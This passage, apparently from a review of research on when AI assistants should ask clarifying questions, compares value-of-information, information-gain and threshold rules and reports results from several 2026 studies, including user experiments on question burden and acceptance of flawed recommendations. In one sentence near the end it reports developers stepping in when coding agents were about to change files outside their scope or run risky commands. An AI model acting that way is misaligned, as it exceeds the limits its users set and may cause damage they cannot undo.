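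Asking only when it lowers expected loss can be equivalent to asking when the chance of error exceeds a threshold. *CAPTURE* (2026) analyses an assistant that can accept something, reject it or ask the user. A wrong decision has a loss of 1, asking has a loss of κ, and the user's answer is wrong with probability ε. If the assistant decides now, its expected loss is its chance of error, e. If it asks and follows the answer, its expected loss is κ + ε. It should therefore ask whenever e exceeds the threshold κ + ε.

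With a cost of 0.05 and answers that are wrong 10% of the time, the threshold is 0.15. If mistakes become ten times as bad, the cost of the same question falls to 0.005 in units of the loss, and the threshold to 0.105. A threshold tuned on one task may therefore be wrong for another. The result also requires that both kinds of mistake be equally bad and that the answers be equally reliable in both cases.

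In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared the three rules in a guessing game with mixed stakes. A language model asked yes-or-no questions to identify one of 100 animals, for 1 point, or one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. They tried nine settings for the simpler rules and compared the best result at each penalty for asking with that of the value-of-information rule, which had no setting to tune. The table shows the scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

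| Price per question | Best simpler rule | Its score | Value of information minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

These scores are evidently totals over several games, because raising the penalty per question by 0.05 lowers the score for asking five questions by 2.75, which is the added penalty for 55 questions.

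Which of the simpler rules works best depends on the penalty for asking a question. The value-of-information rule adjusts to the penalty automatically and performs best at the three lower levels. It also adjusts to the stakes. In one comparison at a single penalty level, it kept asking about a disease for several rounds after the threshold rule had stopped.

The method lost at the two highest penalties per question. With accurate probabilities, it would never do worse on average than acting at once, so the score of −0.96 suggests that the model overestimated how much its questions would help. A designer still has to set the penalty. Dong and colleagues used the same penalty for every question, which they describe as a simplification.

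### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, apply the cost rule to requests in ordinary language. They tested their system, REVOIR, on ambiguous questions such as "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" The user might mean the 1947 film or the 1994 remake. At each turn, REVOIR goes through five steps:

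1. A language model lists five things the user might mean and scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation. Dividing the scores by their total gives the probabilities.
2. The model writes the answer it would give now and rates, from 0 to 1, how well that answer serves each possible meaning. The average rating, weighted by the probabilities, is the expected reward for answering.
3. It proposes five questions. For each question and each meaning, it simulates the user's reply, updates the probabilities, writes a new answer and rates it. The weighted average is the expected reward after asking.
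4. It subtracts the cost of the messages. A message costs nothing up to a word limit, after which the cost rises steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.
5. It asks the best question if that has a higher net value than answering now. Otherwise it answers.

Suppose the user means the 1947 film with probability 0.6 and the remake with probability 0.4. Naming the 1947 actor, Edmund Gwenn, has an expected reward of 0.6. Asking which film the user means raises this to 1, and a short question carries no penalty, so REVOIR asks. But if the user asks which city the film is set in, the answer is New York for both versions, so REVOIR answers without asking.

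### The same system with information gain

The researchers also built REIGN, which works like REVOIR but replaces the reward with certainty, measured as 1 minus the ratio of its beliefs' Shannon entropy to the maximum possible entropy. In the film example, REIGN gives answering now a score of 0.03 and asking which film a score of 1, even if the user only wants to know the city. Because the two systems differ only in what they score, comparing them isolates the effect of using value of information instead of information gain. A third system used the same kind of beliefs with an entropy threshold.

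With GPT-5.4-mini as the language model and no chance to correct the answer, REIGN and the threshold came close to REVOIR in correctness but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller model. The tight word limits are 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the loose limits are 400 and 200. Correctness runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Final answer: questions | Final answer: correctness | Correctable answer: questions + corrections | Correctable answer: correctness |
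|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, tight limits | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 + 1.25 | 0.564 |
| REIGN, tight limits | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 + 1.39 | 0.560 |
| REVOIR, loose limits | 5.57 | 0.553 | 2.58 + 1.27 | 0.562 |
| REIGN, loose limits | 9.06 | 0.536 | 8.53 + 1.67 | 0.556 |
| Entropy threshold | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 + 1.95 | 0.541 |

REVOIR's main advantage is that it asks less, since the differences in correctness are small. Answering immediately scores 0.495, and a model that has seen the right answer scores 0.619.

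Asking questions also brings only a modest benefit. With tight limits and a final answer, REVOIR gains 0.042 in correctness over answering at once, or about 0.02 per question. A user who would give up more than 0.02 of correctness to avoid a question would have been better off with an immediate answer. REVOIR couldn't account for this because short questions carried no penalty. It would have asked fewer questions if each one had carried a penalty.

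The entropy threshold also needed separate tuning for each model. On a scale where 0 is complete uncertainty and 1 is certainty, the best stopping point for final answers was 0.85 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.25 for Llama-3.1-70B. When users could correct the answer, the best point for Llama-3.1-70B rose to 0.85.

Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Models that decided for themselves when to ask generally asked less as their reasoning effort increased, and their correctness did not consistently improve.

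### Corrections in place of questions

If the user can correct a wrong answer, giving an answer is also a way to learn what they meant. In the film example, naming Gwenn is right with probability 0.6. Otherwise, the user says they meant the remake and the assistant gets it right on the second attempt. The expected reward is 0.6 + 0.4 × 1 = 1, the same as for asking first, and REVOIR answers when the two are equal. Answering first saves the user effort, because a question always requires a reply, while an answer needs correcting only 40% of the time.

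The table shows this effect with loose limits, where REVOIR's total fell from 5.57 questions to 3.85 questions and corrections combined. With tight limits it asked about half as many questions, but corrections raised the total from 1.94 to 2.24. Neither REIGN nor the threshold reduced its total.

Programmers often correct an assistant after it has acted. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real sessions with coding agents, found that users pushed back after about 46% of prompts. They interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, and agents stopped to ask for clarification even less often.

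But a correction can replace a question only if the user notices the mistake and can easily undo it. For example, an assistant that serves nuts to someone with an allergy can't rely on being corrected.

### Household tasks

REVOIR's largest gains came in ADAPT, a simulated kitchen where an assistant prepares breakfast for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Each question carried a penalty of only 0.0005 on a scale where satisfying every preference earns 1. The table lists new users separately from users whose preferences were available for training or as examples.

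| Method | Questions | Preferences satisfied, familiar users | Preferences satisfied, new users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tuned to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 10 | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Always ask | 22 | 52.1% | 50.8% |
| REVOIR, whole profiles, no examples | 2 | 35.0% | 33.0% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, no examples | 2 | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| REVOIR, separate preferences, with examples | 2 | 58.8% | 56.0% |
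| Knows the true preferences | 0 | 65.5% | 65.5% |

The best version of REVOIR beats the fine-tuned system by 13 to 15 percentage points while asking about a fifth as many questions. But much of this gain comes from how it represents its beliefs. When REVOIR kept a probability for each complete profile of preferences, it did little better than never asking. Giving each preference its own probability added about 16 points with the same decision rule, and examples of other users' preferences added about 7 more. The results don't show how much value of information contributed, because they don't include a test of REIGN.

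### Simulated users and judges

Language models played the users in all these tests. Nine people checked the film-style questions by reading logged conversations and judging whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but would have accepted 10 of the 18 answers it rejected. Six of those ten looked satisfactory but conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than simulated ones do, and sometimes leave with a wrong answer.

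REVOIR still performed well when an inattentive simulated user replied to 20% of questions with remarks such as "Just go with your best guess."

A language model also judged the answers. Where people preferred one of two answers, the judge agreed with them in 41 of 57 cases. It did not penalise length, which favoured covering several interpretations in one answer instead of asking. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for example, answered the Santa question by listing the actors from four versions. When it reasoned first and then answered without asking a question, it scored higher than every system that asked questions.

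REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination.

### How people react to being asked

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied 180 people using an assistant for everyday decisions. The six scenarios were choosing earbuds, a smart lock, a trip to New York, an apartment, a car and a restaurant for a group dinner. Each scenario had three parts, and the researchers prepared one question with two reasonable options for each part, making 18 questions. For the group dinner, the questions were whether to go somewhere special or somewhere close, eat early or late, and pay in advance or at the table.

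Half the participants got a recommendation without any questions, and the assistant chose all three options at random. The other half answered two of the three questions, and the assistant followed their answers and chose the remaining option at random. The study rotated which two questions the assistant asked, so it measures the effect of asking questions, not of choosing them well. GPT-5 had written three candidates for each question, and two researchers had picked the ones they rated highest.

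| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the assistant (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Recommendations where the participant asked for a different option out of personal preference | 19% | 11% |
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Sound recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

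Participants found the questions useful, with average ratings of 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10. They found answering hardly burdensome, with an average agreement of 2.8 out of 7 that it took extra effort. They answered two multiple-choice questions per decision, and a longer series might be more of a burden.

The drop in requests for a different option shows that the answers helped the assistant meet some preferences it would otherwise have missed. But users didn't ask for a change for most of their unmet preferences. When the assistant chooses randomly between two options, it has a 50% chance of choosing the one the user would not have picked. At least one option would therefore be wrong in 87.5% of recommendations without questions and in 50% of those with two questions. In both groups, users requested a different option in only about a fifth as many recommendations as would have had a wrong one.

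Most participants may have cared little about these choices, in which case asking about them was worth less than it seems. But if they cared and either didn't notice or didn't bother to object, an assistant can't rely on users to correct it. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, and participants did not have to live with the results.

Asking questions can also make people more likely to accept a flawed recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each participant saw broke a stated requirement while still following any preference the participant had given. For example, the smart lock had to be ready within a week, but a component would take two weeks to arrive. People who had answered questions accepted more of these flawed recommendations. They were also more likely to accept a flaw in a part of the recommendation they had answered a question about (60%) than elsewhere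 (43%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that people treated those parts as settled, or read the personalised text less closely because it looked right.

None of the stopping rules above accounts for this risk. If one recommendation in ten breaks a requirement, a 13-percentage-point rise in acceptance means users accept a flawed recommendation in an extra 1.3% of cases. That may be minor for earbuds, but not for a meal that must be nut-free.

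### How many questions people will answer

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) let people stop whenever they liked. The researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter model on image descriptions with up to 15 details removed. The model questioned a simulated user and was rewarded for the share of missing details it recovered. With a patient simulated user, training raised that share from 28% to 78%.

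In the study with real users, 76 people tried to recreate photographs with an image generator. They wrote a request, then answered up to 15 questions, one at a time, stopping after a median of three. For comparison, the best restaurant-finding method described earlier needed about 53 rounds for an adventurous diner.

| Average per image | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
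| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Total time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

The trained model got better results with 43% fewer questions, but the questions and answers were longer, so the total number of words rose by 37%. Total time fell by 18%. The value-of-information rule by Dong and colleagues penalizes each question, while REVOIR penalizes each word, so they could give different results on whether training made the assistant less demanding.

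Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that people keep answering while they feel something important is missing, and stop once they have said enough. If so, a user's patience depends on the questions, and designers can't look up a fixed number for it. The participants were paid, with the promise of a performance bonus, and could see the target photograph. People who are less sure what they want may behave differently.

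The trained models were less good at deciding when to stop asking questions. In simulations where they could make this decision, they stopped too early on average and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when they had to ask one question for each missing detail.

### Interrupting a longer task

How much a question burdens the user also depends on when it arrives. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) reports a five-day field study in which a programming assistant made 229 unprompted offers of help. Developers were most receptive at natural breaks in their work, such as after saving a set of changes, and often found offers during focused work disruptive. The study looked at offers of help rather than clarifying questions, but both interrupt the user.

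Developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) mainly wanted agents to check in before departing from the plan or the scope of the task. About a third had stepped in because an agent was about to change files it shouldn't touch or run a risky command. Asking first is especially useful in these cases because a correction afterwards may come too late.

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) weighs the better information gained by asking a question in the middle of a long task against the interruption and delay it causes. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers one person who supervises several tasks at once. Every question about one task uses attention that the others may need, so an agent may do better to search for the missing information itself. If it does ask, it can keep working on something else until the reply arrives.
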